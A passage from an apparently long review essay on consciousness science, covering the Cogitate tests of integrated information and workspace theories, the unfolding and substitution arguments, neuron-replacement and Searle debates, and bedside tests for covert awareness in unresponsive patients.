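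They also suggested that the synchrony might occur in slower rhythms than they had predicted. The patient recordings did contain some slow synchrony for up to 0.75 seconds, but this was mostly the direct response to the picture, and it ended well before the longer pictures did. Their other suggestion, which concerns eye movements, is more promising. People make tiny eye movements even when they try to keep still, and in this study these became more frequent after half a second. Each movement shifts the picture onto different neurons in the early visual areas, so an electrode there could lose the signal while the experience continued unchanged. This might also explain why information about the direction of a face faded. Experimenters could test this explanation by recording from many more neurons and tracking the eyes precisely.

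The supporters also claimed the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The study can't support that conclusion, because every participant's prefrontal cortex was working throughout, and many prefrontal electrodes responded whenever a picture appeared. To show sufficiency, someone would have to silence the prefrontal cortex and find that people still see faces. The theory's supporters predict that result, and the ultrasound experiment that Freeman and his co-authors have proposed is close to such a test.

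Gibbons and colleagues summarise Cogitate as favouring integrated information theory on location and timing, and partly favouring workspace theory on connections. This summary reports the scores fairly, but the scores don't show how unequal the tests were. Integrated information theory did best on a prediction that most theories of vision would share, and failed on one specific to it.

### What the results can't settle

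Cogitate tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, rather than their central claims. To predict synchrony from phi, a supporter has to assume that phi is highest at the back of the cortex, that the neurons there influence one another in the expected way, and that this influence shows up as a shared gamma rhythm. If the rhythm is missing, the last assumption is the easiest to give up.

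The consortium followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction and are often right not to. He judged a repaired theory by whether it makes new predictions that turn out to be true. By this standard, the suggestion about eye movements is a good repair because it makes a prediction that could fail. The new condition on ignition is a good repair only if workspace supporters also say how to tell whether a participant has noticed the end of a picture.

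The other main limitation is that every picture was visible, so the experimenters could not tell activity that belongs to the experience from activity that visual processing would produce anyway. Some of the lasting activity at the back of the cortex might also occur when people fail to see a picture. The consortium replies that it was testing whether certain events are necessary for experience, not looking for the neural correlate of consciousness, and that a clear experience without the event is enough to show the event isn't necessary. This is a good defence of the conclusions drawn from failed predictions, provided the recordings would have detected the event. It does little to support the conclusions drawn from successful predictions, so the failures are more informative.

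The consortium planned a second experiment, in which distracted people miss some pictures that are physically as strong as the ones they see. ARC-COGITATE lists separate registered plans for the fMRI and MEG versions. The two theories disagree about which brain activity just before a picture appears affects whether people see it. According to workspace theory, high activity in prefrontal and parietal areas means that the workspace is busy, so people should be more likely to miss the picture. According to integrated information theory, people should be more likely to see the picture if their visual areas are already excitable or in synchrony. These predictions are clear, but the experiment has the old problem that the brain usually processes missed pictures less well than seen ones.

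Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had the more basic objection that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory. The paper gives him some support. The inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the prefrontal cortex, was on an extended list of areas for integrated information theory, so the team left it out of the prefrontal areas when checking whether the prefrontal cortex improved decoding. The only electrode that responded at both the beginning and the end of a picture was in this groove. One electrode would not have rescued workspace theory, but the two sides should not both be able to claim the same area.

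### Predictions that several theories share

Joel Snyder, another critic, told The New York Times that other theories could have produced the same predictions. This is clearly true of some of them. Higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience have the same problem with missing details as workspace theory, though those in which it only makes content elsewhere conscious do not. A theory can therefore fail together with similar theories, and a theory that does better than its rival may do so because of an idea it shares with a third.

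In *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026), Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige tried to measure how common this is. They checked which of twelve accounts of consciousness make predictions about each of ten things that experimenters could measure. Ten of the accounts concern how particular contents become conscious, and nine of those make a stated or implied prediction about the activity in the cortex that goes with it. Most of the accounts make no prediction about several other measurements, such as how many competing actions a person is considering.

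The experiments were just as concentrated. Of the 45 that met the paper's rule for testing a theory, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures and none used pleasant or unpleasant content. Under the loosest rule, 6 of 57 experiments used such content. This is a striking gap, because the field aims to explain pain as well as the sight of a face.

An experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness if they make opposite predictions about the same quantity. Cogitate's second prediction was of this kind, since one theory required continuous activity and the other required bursts. If both theories predict the same result, the experiment can challenge them but can't distinguish between them. The paper concludes that experiments can have this limitation because theories are often tested on the same quantities. This is only partly right, since a count of which theories mention cortical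 activity does not show how often they predict the same thing about it.

The authors warn that a measurement no theory mentions cannot decide between theories. Among the neglected measurements, they found only one on which theories might make conflicting predictions. In supramodular interaction theory, consciousness is needed when two systems compete for control of voluntary muscles, as when someone holds their breath against the urge to breathe. A conflict confined to the body's automatic functions should therefore remain unconscious. The authors read predictive-processing and higher-order theories as allowing such a conflict to become conscious, but supporters of those theories have not said so explicitly. Testing this would also require a way to tell, without relying on a person's report, whether they are aware of their internal organs, and no validated method exists.

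Their sample makes the exact numbers unreliable. They chose the theories and studies by judgement, and one author checked the other's classifications. Three of the ten measurements also overlap with the authors' own theory. The most useful finding is probably that emotional content was missing, because designers of the next joint test could easily include it.

### Repeating the test in animals

Gibbons and colleagues plan a similar test in macaques and mice. The animals will see or hear clear stimuli and respond only to certain targets, while fine probes record from individual neurons in several parts of the cortex. The probes should help with the shortage of electrodes in the early visual areas. If lasting synchrony is still missing, supporters of integrated information theory will find it much harder to blame the recordings.

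The animal study also includes an intervention, which Cogitate lacked. On some trials the experimenters will disturb the prefrontal cortex, using electric current in macaques and light that silences neurons in mice. They will then check whether they can still decode the stimulus from the parietal cortex and the sensory areas. If the prefrontal cortex sustains a broadcast, disturbing it should change what the parietal cortex represents, but if the prefrontal cortex is not needed, the stimulus should still be decodable.

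The rules for passing are too loose to force a choice between the theories. In mice, workspace theory passes if silencing the prefrontal cortex makes decoding from the parietal cortex worse. Integrated information theory passes if decoding from the parietal and sensory areas remains above chance. Suppose two stimuli are equally common and silencing the prefrontal cortex lowers decoding accuracy in the parietal cortex from 90 to 70 per cent. Decoding is worse but still well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so both theories pass. The experimenters could fix this by agreeing in advance how large a drop each theory allows.

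The timing rule has also become easier for workspace theory to pass. The theory needs only stable information in the prefrontal and parietal cortex when the stimulus begins, and its supporters have committed only weakly to a burst at the end. The human prefrontal recordings of faces and objects would probably have met the requirement for the start. The theory can also pass without the prefrontal cortex keeping the content active for as long as the animal perceives it, although the same protocol gives this sustained activity as the theory's prediction.

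Even a clear result would not show what the mice experience. If the sensory cortex still represents a picture after the prefrontal cortex goes silent, the mouse may still see it, or its visual system may be processing it unconsciously, as workspace theory would allow. The experimenters assume that the animals are conscious of every stimulus, so they have no unseen stimuli for comparison. People could at least say whether the picture had changed, so suppressing the human prefrontal cortex with ultrasound would be a more direct test, if researchers can make it work.

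## Telling a physical cause from a computational one

If the ultrasound experiment succeeded, silencing one circuit would make people stop seeing while the rest of the brain carried on. The ultrasound would have changed the voltages across the membranes of millions of cells. It would also have changed the signals those cells sent, and therefore the computation they carried out. Either change could explain the loss of sight. Almost every intervention in a brain changes both at once, so Searle's two tests could identify the right circuit without showing which of its features matters.

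Consciousness has at least three candidate causes. According to computational functionalism, any system that performs the right computation is conscious. On a second view, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, whatever they are made of. The best-known example is integrated information theory (IIT). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that, under IIT, a silicon chip with the same causal structure as a network of neurons would have the same consciousness. On a third view, the living material itself matters. All three views imply that a healthy person who is awake is conscious, but they disagree about stranger systems, most of which exist only in thought experiments.

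### Replacing neurons with chips

In the 1990s, Chalmers developed the best-known argument for the computational side. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a tiny chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, until none are left. At every stage you behave just as you would have without the operation, and if anyone asks, you say that tomatoes still look red.

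If chips can't support consciousness, yours must disappear at some point as they replace your neurons. It might disappear suddenly, but then replacing a single neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none. Or it might fade, so that halfway through, tomatoes would look faintly pink to you while you sincerely judged them to be bright red, although nothing had gone wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that your experience would stay the same.

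In another version, the surgeons leave your neurons in place, install a duplicate circuit of chips beside some of them, and add a switch. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flicking the switch back and forth could change your experience of a tomato from red to blue and back without your noticing. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, state Chalmers's general principle as the claim that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences.

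A chip might not be able to do everything a neuron does. Neurons release chemicals that drift to other cells, respond to hormones and change their own connections. A chip that copied only the electrical pulses would soon make its neighbours behave differently, and one that copied everything might have to be very like a living cell. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to perform the operation, but Chalmers only needs it to be possible in principle.

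The step from what you would judge to what you would experience is weaker. With the chips, you would say the same things whatever happened to your experience, so surgeons who performed the operation and asked you about it would not learn whether your experience had changed. The argument depends on the intuition that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience. People may sometimes be very wrong about it. On Phillips's view, the blindsight patient GY had visual experiences in his blind field but denied them for decades. But those experiences would have been dim, and a cautious criterion for reporting them would explain his denials. The patient with the chips would be mistaken about almost everything, and a cautious criterion would not explain that. The intuition therefore deserves some weight, but it cannot replace a test.

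If the replacement argument succeeds, it counts against the need for living tissue, but it does not establish computational functionalism. The finished brain has one chip for each neuron, connected in the same way, so a supporter of IIT could agree that it is conscious because of its causal structure. The same supporter could deny that an ordinary computer simulating the brain is conscious, because the computer is built quite differently, with a few processors working through the neurons in turn.

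### Storms, sums and living bodies

Searle's case against computation began with the difference between simulating something and producing it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his 1980 remark that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. A program can reproduce the pattern of a process without its causal powers, and Searle thought that brains produce minds through their causal powers. He held that any conscious machine would need powers equivalent to the brain's, and that running a program alone would never provide them.

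Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. He answered that the camera would only supply more symbols for the program to manipulate.

Searle's argument depends on its choice of examples. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add. A simulated brain has consciousness if consciousness is like addition, but not if it is like rain. Searle showed that simulating something is not always enough to produce it, and a computational functionalist can agree. Ma and Kanai conclude the same about photosynthesis. A simulated chloroplast makes no glucose, because making glucose takes the actual chemistry, but the dispute is over whether consciousness does too.

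Searle also left open which causal powers matter. Seth's biological naturalism is one attempt to identify them. He suspects they are the powers of a living system, which must use energy and repair itself to keep existing. This fits his view that perception grew out of the brain's regulation of the body. It also points to a real difference between brains and computers. A program can move to another machine and run as before, but what a living cell does is hard to separate from the work of keeping itself alive.

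The weak step in this argument is inferring what consciousness requires from where it came from. Every creature that is clearly conscious is alive, but it also has neurons, looped wiring and a great deal of information to process. Metabolism might be part of what experience consists in, or it might equally be a background condition like the blood supply, which matters because neurons stop signalling without it. To show that metabolism is more than a background condition, supporters would need evidence that it affects experience other than through its effects on the brain's signals.

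Ma and Kanai mention an argument by Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig. Engineers design digital chips so that nothing can make them depart from their program. If consciousness itself affects how a system's physical state develops, it cannot do so in these chips, so they cannot be conscious. That is a large assumption, but the argument at least suggests looking for living neurons that do things the best computational model of them would not predict.

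### The same answers from a different network

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises a different difficulty for the view that causal structure matters. The two-node network used earlier to illustrate phi, IIT's measure of integration, can show how the argument works. Nodes A and B are each off (0) or on (1), and at every step each copies the other's previous state. The network's starting state stands for what a subject sees, and its state two steps later stands for the subject's report.

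| Start (A, B) | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A second network, with six nodes, has one pair for each column of the table. Each node in the second pair copies the opposite node in the first pair, and each node in the third pair copies the opposite node in the second. This network is feedforward, which means that signals travel in only one direction. It fits the table exactly. The only difference is that the columns now stand for three pairs of nodes instead of one pair at three moments.

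In the original network, each node affects the other, so any cut between them changes how the pair works, and phi is above zero. In the copy, no signals run from later pairs to earlier ones, so blocking that direction changes nothing, and phi is zero. According to IIT, the original therefore has a minimal experience and the copy has none, although they give the same report in all four cases.

Supporters of the theory already knew this. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, their 2014 statement of the theory, included a more complicated pair of networks that gave the same outputs over at least four time steps, for 6,561 possible inputs. Larger networks can be unfolded too, but the copies need more nodes. If a network runs for one second in steps of a millisecond, the simplest copy needs about a thousand nodes for every original one. Given enough nodes, a feedforward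 network can imitate any input-output behaviour to any desired accuracy. A feedforward copy of a brain would therefore give the same reports of dreams, toothache and switches in binocular rivalry as the original.

Doerig and colleagues also give an example that involves only part of a brain. Suppose surgeons replace someone's hearing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain the same pulses as before. The person will say that the rain still sounds like music. The argument then goes as follows:

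1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that they ultimately check against people's reports.
2. Any system with loops has a feedforward counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two except by looking inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that something inside a system is a sign of consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

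If supporters of IIT accept that the person with the implant still hears, the theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could ever show that they are right.

An engineer can also do the reverse, inserting a device with enormous phi into a feedforward network and letting the next few layers undo whatever the device did to the signal. The outputs stay the same, but IIT now implies that the machine is highly conscious. With a suitable device, IIT would imply that the machine was smelling ham while it reported seeing a cat.

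Doerig and colleagues do not deny that integration and consciousness go together in people, but they explain it differently. Networks with loops usually need fewer neurons to do the same work than networks without them, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. An efficient brain that is processing a lot of information will therefore be highly integrated, whether or not its experience consists in that integration. This is a serious rival explanation for the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia that IIT's supporters rely on.

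They think computational theories avoid this objection. A workspace, for example, could be a chain of layers, each copying the last, from which other processes read information at any point. This would broadcast the information without any signal returning to an earlier layer. Recurrent processing theory also avoids the objection if recurrent signals matter only because they organise the picture. If the loops themselves matter, the theory faces the same objection as IIT.

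### When reports and theories come apart

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argued that the trouble is much more general. Anyone testing a theory compares two things. The first is the experience that the theory predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan. The second is the experience that the experimenter infers, usually from a report. If o stands for all the data from a trial, the theory fails when

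inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts.

If an experimenter replaces the system with another that gives the same report but works differently inside, the inference stays the same because it rests on the report, but the prediction may change completely. For the two small networks, the experimenter must infer the same thing both times, while IIT predicts an experience in one case and none in the other, so at least one prediction doesn't match the inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if reports and internal data can vary independently, such a substitution exists for every possible report, so either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

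A theorist might avoid this problem by tying the prediction to the inference, for example by defining consciousness as whatever information is available for report. But the two could then never differ, so no experimental result could count against the theory.

Temperature avoids this problem because a thermometer and a measurement of molecular motion provide separate evidence. With consciousness, the same physical system produces both the brain data and the report, and nobody has a separate instrument for measuring the experience. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that if a theory identifies consciousness with a causal structure that need not affect behaviour, finding neural correlates will not be enough to confirm it.

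Computational theories are less safe from this argument than Doerig and colleagues thought. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies it to programs. For anything a program can compute, there is a shortest program that computes it. A theory might imply that a system is conscious because its program contains a workspace or monitors its own states, but the shortest program with the same outputs may do neither. If the theory treats the two programs differently, substituting one for the other produces a mismatch. If it must always treat them alike, the inner workings are irrelevant and the theory is only about behaviour.

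Hoel's own solution is to tie consciousness to continual learning, because a network that never changes cannot replace one that keeps learning. This is hard to reconcile with patients without medial temporal lobes, who see normally but can't later remember what they saw. They don't refute the idea, because they can learn in other ways. Learning also probably doesn't prevent every substitution. Over a fixed period, an engineer could apparently unfold a learning network too, by treating the changing strength of each connection as another value for the next layer to copy.

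### Looking inside, and starting with people

One reply is that evidence can come from inside a system as well as from its inputs and outputs. If you opened the head of someone who claimed to be in pain and found a huge table of prepared answers, you would have a reason to doubt the claim. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence of IIT that argues along these lines. According to that defence, it is fair to give a person more credit than an unknown device because of what we know about the human brain.

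The second reply is that researchers should first establish a theory in humans, whose reports are trustworthy, and only then apply it elsewhere. The feedforward copy's reports would not count against the theory, because nobody has shown that such reports are reliable.

These are the same reply. The proof works because the inference depends only on the report. If experimenters may also consider what kind of system made the report, they can trust a person's report and doubt the copy's. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make the behaviour of every other creature worthless as evidence, so that an animal writhing in apparent pain could never contradict a theory. But researchers can give more weight to behaviour with causes similar to those of our own behaviour, as most people already do when they take a dog's yelp more seriously than a toy's.

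Their other objection is harder to answer. Something similar to a substitution might be possible in human brains, for example if magnetic stimulation changed what a theory measures without changing what the person reports. The theory's supporters would then have to choose between the person's report and their own prediction, and they could not explain the conflict by saying that the subject is a robot.

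The replies therefore show that IIT could gain support in the ordinary way, but not that it has. Loops, broadcasting and metabolism all occur together in people, so even many experiments linking consciousness to one of them may support the other two equally well. Extrapolating from those experiments to a machine will then give different answers depending on which of the three is treated as the cause. Starting with humans helps only if researchers can separate the three in humans.

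IIT's supporters also defend the theory on the grounds that it starts from experience rather than behaviour. For Kleiner and Hoel, this would remove the need for testing only if the whole theory followed uniquely from the facts of experience, which it does not. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that the theory undermines its own foundation. If consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, as the theory implies, we cannot trust what people say about their experience, including the statements on which its axioms rest. According to IIT, a feedforward copy of Tononi would write down the same axioms without having any experience.

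This result is uncomfortable, but it does not show that consciousness does nothing. An electric motor could move a car just as well as a petrol engine, but in a petrol car the engine is still what moves it. Similarly, the loops in Tononi's brain help to cause what he writes, even if a different brain could write it without them. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* more reasonably requires that whatever a theory identifies with consciousness should help explain how the system behaves. The loops in a brain meet this requirement, but IIT's supporters have yet to show that phi explains anything more once we know what the loops do.

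### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023 more than a hundred academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Mind Matters' *Leading Consciousness Theory Slammed as “Pseudoscience.” Huh?* (2023) quotes their objection that, according to the theory, an idle grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a person, and very early human fetuses and clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish are probably conscious too. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes their main reason for the label, which they thought should apply until someone could test the theory as a whole, instead of "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. They felt a duty to protect the public from misinformation, though they did not claim that the theory had no intellectual merit.

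The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), a revised version of the case, called the theory unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle". Its signatories include Doerig, Cleeremans, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Fleming, who works on a rival theory. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field. They pointed out that consciousness has been an orthodox scientific subject for only about three decades. The theory's supporters accept that two systems can behave alike but differ in consciousness, and see this as a reason to begin with experience.

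The critics are right about the components, since IIT's best result in Cogitate was on a prediction that most theories of vision share. IIT's strange implications are a weaker reason to reject it. As Kleiner and Hoel note, we would need some independent idea of what a grid of gates experiences to tell whether a prediction about it is wrong, and a feeling that the grid must experience nothing is not evidence.

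The claim that IIT is untestable is partly right, because nobody knows how to test whether consciousness consists in phi. But the substitution argument also threatens most other theories, including some that the signatories favour, so it can't justify singling out IIT. IIT's supporters also committed to a distinctive prediction about synchrony in Cogitate, and it failed. It would be fairer to tell the public that IIT is a scientific theory whose central claim nobody can yet test.

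### Whose computation is it?

Searle raised a foundational problem for computational functionalism by arguing that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. A pocket calculator is only an electronic circuit, and it adds because people read its states as numbers. We could also describe a stomach as processing information about digestion. Since consciousness does not depend on how anyone describes it, he concluded that it can't be computation.

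A logic gate is a simple example of this. Suppose a gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate gives 1 whenever either input is 1, so it computes OR. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Alexander Lerchner revived the objection in 2026 with the example of a sequence of voltages that someone could read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock prices.

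Ma and Kanai accept that we choose the labels, but they point out that our choice doesn't affect how the system would respond if someone interfered with it. If you lower one input of the gate, its output goes low, whatever you call the voltages. They propose that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on this causal organisation rather than on the labels. Any relevant property must survive a change of labels, belong to a system whose parts constrain one another, and show up in how the system responds to interference.

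To illustrate, they compare a table of stored answers with a small network that settles into remembered patterns. The network corrects a slight disturbance to one node, but a larger disturbance tips it into a different pattern. The table may give the same answers in normal use, but disturbing it produces neither effect.

Bishop and Nasuto think this approach still depends on an observer's choices. Before anyone can say how a system responds to interference, someone has to decide where the system ends, which of its states count as different and how to match them to a computation, and in their view the physical facts do not settle those choices. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists make the first two choices, but reply that such a choice can turn out to be wrong. If a researcher divides a brain into parts and predicts what will happen when one fails, the experiment may show that the division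 was a bad one, whereas no experiment could show that it was wrong to call a high voltage 0.

Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument on this point. Every science has to choose what to measure, and the heart pumps blood whatever cardiologists choose to measure. Ma and Kanai have not shown that the organisation they describe is enough for consciousness, and they don't claim to have. Bishop and Nasuto may still be right that experience depends on metabolism, but they need an argument that doesn't rely on the role of the observer.

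By requiring parts that constrain one another, however, Ma and Kanai rule out the table of answers and apparently the feedforward copy as well, even when their reports match a person's perfectly. Doerig and colleagues criticised IIT for taking the same position. If a theorist defines computation loosely enough for any system with the right outputs to qualify, the theory becomes behaviourism, but if the definition includes the system's own causal organisation, the theory becomes open to substitution. The computational and causal-structure views are therefore closer than their supporters usually suggest, and they differ mostly over how much of the structure matters.

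### Evidence that would favour either side

If a copy gives the same reports as the original, that can't settle the dispute, since all sides expect this from a good enough copy. Cases in which the brain carries out the same computation by different physical means would be more useful. Different anaesthetics, for example, act on different molecules. If one disturbance of information processing marked the loss of experience under every drug, in dreamless sleep and after injury more reliably than any physical measure did, that would favour computation. The finding by He that conscious vision involves different brain regions and timings on different occasions would also favour computation if researchers could show that the computation stayed the same. A physical property, such as the rate at which cells use energy, would support the biological side if it predicted differences in experience even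 after researchers had matched how well people processed the stimulus.

The mouse experiment on disabling silent neurons should in theory test causal structure, because IIT predicts that disabling them would change the animal's experience. But Ma and Kanai could predict a change too, because on their account a computation includes what the neurons would have done. The result would also be hard to observe. If activity stayed the same throughout the brain, the mouse would behave the same way, since that activity moves its muscles. If activity changed, supporters of other theories could say that the new activity had changed the experience. The experiment will be informative only if the rival theorists agree in advance on some other sign of what the mouse perceives.

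Implants may eventually provide a better test. Suppose a device replaced a small part of the visual cortex on one side and sent the neighbouring cells every pulse they would normally have received. If the patient reported nothing unusual, computational functionalism would have passed a test it could have failed, although the patient might be wrong, as in Chalmers's thought experiment. If the patient said that half the world had lost its colour, something besides the pulses, such as the living tissue's chemistry or electric field, must normally affect the neighbouring cells. Functionalists could add that to the computation and try again. They could keep doing so indefinitely unless they said before the operation how much detail an implant must copy and what they would conclude if the colour did not come back.

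## Detecting consciousness in patients who cannot respond

Doctors can use findings about consciousness without knowing whether its cause is physical or computational, because their patients all have living human brains and the rival views mostly agree about such patients. But nearly all the findings in humans come from people who could say what they had experienced, either at the time or after waking up, and some people with severe brain injuries can't speak, gesture or press a button. These patients are therefore the first test of whether the findings apply to subjects who give no report.

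Doctors classify these patients by their behavior. People in a coma don't open their eyes. People in a vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but make only reflex movements. People in a minimally conscious state sometimes do things that seem deliberate. Those who follow a moving object with their eyes but never obey a command are "minimally conscious minus", and those who sometimes obey one are "minimally conscious plus". The standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, has 23 items that test for such behavior. A patient who understands every word but can't move will do badly on it, and many patients respond on one day and not on the next.

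### Imagining tennis

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who, according to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis whenever she heard "tennis" and walking around her house whenever she heard "house". *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reports that "tennis" activated the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and "house" activated the parahippocampal gyrus and other areas that people use to find their way. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. According to *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness*, these two tasks later proved the most reliable in individual volunteers and became the standard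 ones.

An early objection, which appears in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, was that her brain might have reacted automatically to what she heard. The word "tennis" could activate movement areas without any decision to cooperate, and perhaps without any experience. Some patients' brains process speech even though the patients show no sign of following instructions, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* treats them as a separate group.

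Later work makes an automatic reaction a less likely explanation. Patients now have to keep performing the task for minutes, which takes memory and attention as well as understanding. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* describes a study of 54 patients in which five could change their brain activity at will. One of the five answered simple questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". The wording of the questions didn't indicate which activity to imagine, so a reflex response to a word can't explain the answers.

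Researchers can also run the test with EEG, which is cheaper than a scanner and works at the bedside. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. When researchers asked the patient to try to move each hand, just four electrodes on the scalp picked up signs of the attempts.

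A patient who passes one of these tests is in effect giving a report without using any muscles. The test therefore relies on the same bridging principle as a button press, that people who can deliberately respond to something are conscious of it. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a patient is not conscious. The patient might be deaf, asleep or unable to understand language, or might forget the instruction halfway through, and still be conscious.

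### How many patients the tests miss

The largest study so far is by Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Six centres tested 353 adults with a scanner, EEG or both. At the bedside, 241 patients did not respond to commands, but 60 of them (25 per cent) followed commands in at least one of the brain tests. Doctors call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, yet the same kinds of test detected command-following in only 43 of them (38 per cent).

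The tests therefore miss most of the patients who are known to follow commands, and they presumably miss many covert cases too. We can estimate how many. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the proportion of real cases it detects (a different quantity from d′). If p is the proportion of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, then

detection rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

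Suppose the sensitivity is 38 per cent, as in the responsive patients, and the test wrongly detects 5 per cent of those who can't follow commands. Then

p = (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05) = 0.61

On these figures, about 61 per cent of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. About 5 of the 60 detections would be false, and roughly half of the 181 patients with negative results could follow commands.

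Both rates are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot when they do:

| Sensitivity | No false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| 38% | 66% | 61% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 70% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

It isn't clear which row is right. Patients who can't respond at the bedside may have worse injuries than those who can, which would make them harder to detect. But some may think fairly normally and have damage mainly to the pathways for movement, which would make them easier to detect. The centres had tested their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers and detected 70 to 100 per cent of them.

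The false-positive rate is even less certain. The centres chose strict statistical thresholds, but nobody can count the false positives without knowing which patients are unable to follow commands. Patients who had both a scan and an EEG, who account for 36 of the 60 detections, had two chances of a false positive. If each test had a 5 per cent false-positive rate and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent.

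The two methods also agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates, or that the methods measure somewhat different things. Either is plausible, but false positives would also make the methods disagree. Researchers could check for false positives by playing patients the same words without asking them to do anything, and counting how often the analysis gives a positive result.

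The 25 per cent figure also includes minimally conscious minus patients, who already show behavioural signs of awareness, so it is not quite a rate of covert consciousness. The tests detected 32 of these 101 patients. Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, they detected 28, or one in five. *Can she hear me?* gives "up to 1 in 4" for patients with a vegetative diagnosis, which is a little high for this study. With the same assumed rates as before, one in five implies that about 45 per cent of patients in a coma or vegetative state can follow commands.

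None of these percentages applies to unresponsive patients in general. The detection rate ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres used different methods and tested different patients. Many patients had survived for months and had families who enrolled them in research. The rate also varied with the cause of injury, from 36 per cent among unresponsive patients with traumatic injuries to 9 per cent among those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually after a cardiac arrest.

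### Sending a pulse through the cortex

A test that asks nothing of the patient would avoid many of these problems. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced one called the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. They started from the idea, shared with integrated information theory, that every experience is a unified whole and differs from countless other possible experiences. A brain that supports experience should therefore have areas that affect one another but don't all do the same thing. To find out whether a brain is like this, the researchers stimulate it and measure how complicated the response is:

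1. A coil on the head sends a magnetic pulse into one spot on the cortex, and 60 electrodes record the brain's response for 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this 150 times or more and average the recordings, which removes most of the unrelated activity.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response came from. It then makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enters 1 wherever the activity is too strong to be chance and 0 everywhere else.
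3. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, measures how much of the table is repetition.
4. The researchers divide the result by the value expected for a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s. Without this correction, a table consisting almost entirely of 0s would score low however irregularly its few 1s were arranged.

The compression program reads through the digits and counts how many times it meets a sequence that it can't copy from earlier ones. Take two rows of sixteen digits, each with eight 1s:

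0101010101010101

0010111001101001

The first row gives a count of 3, because after the first two digits everything is repetition. The second gives a count of 6.

The index depends on more than the size of the response, as one volunteer's results show. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses in many areas, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief response near the coil, and the PCI fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep activated much of the cortex, but the areas responded in nearly the same way, so the table was repetitive and the PCI was only 0.23.

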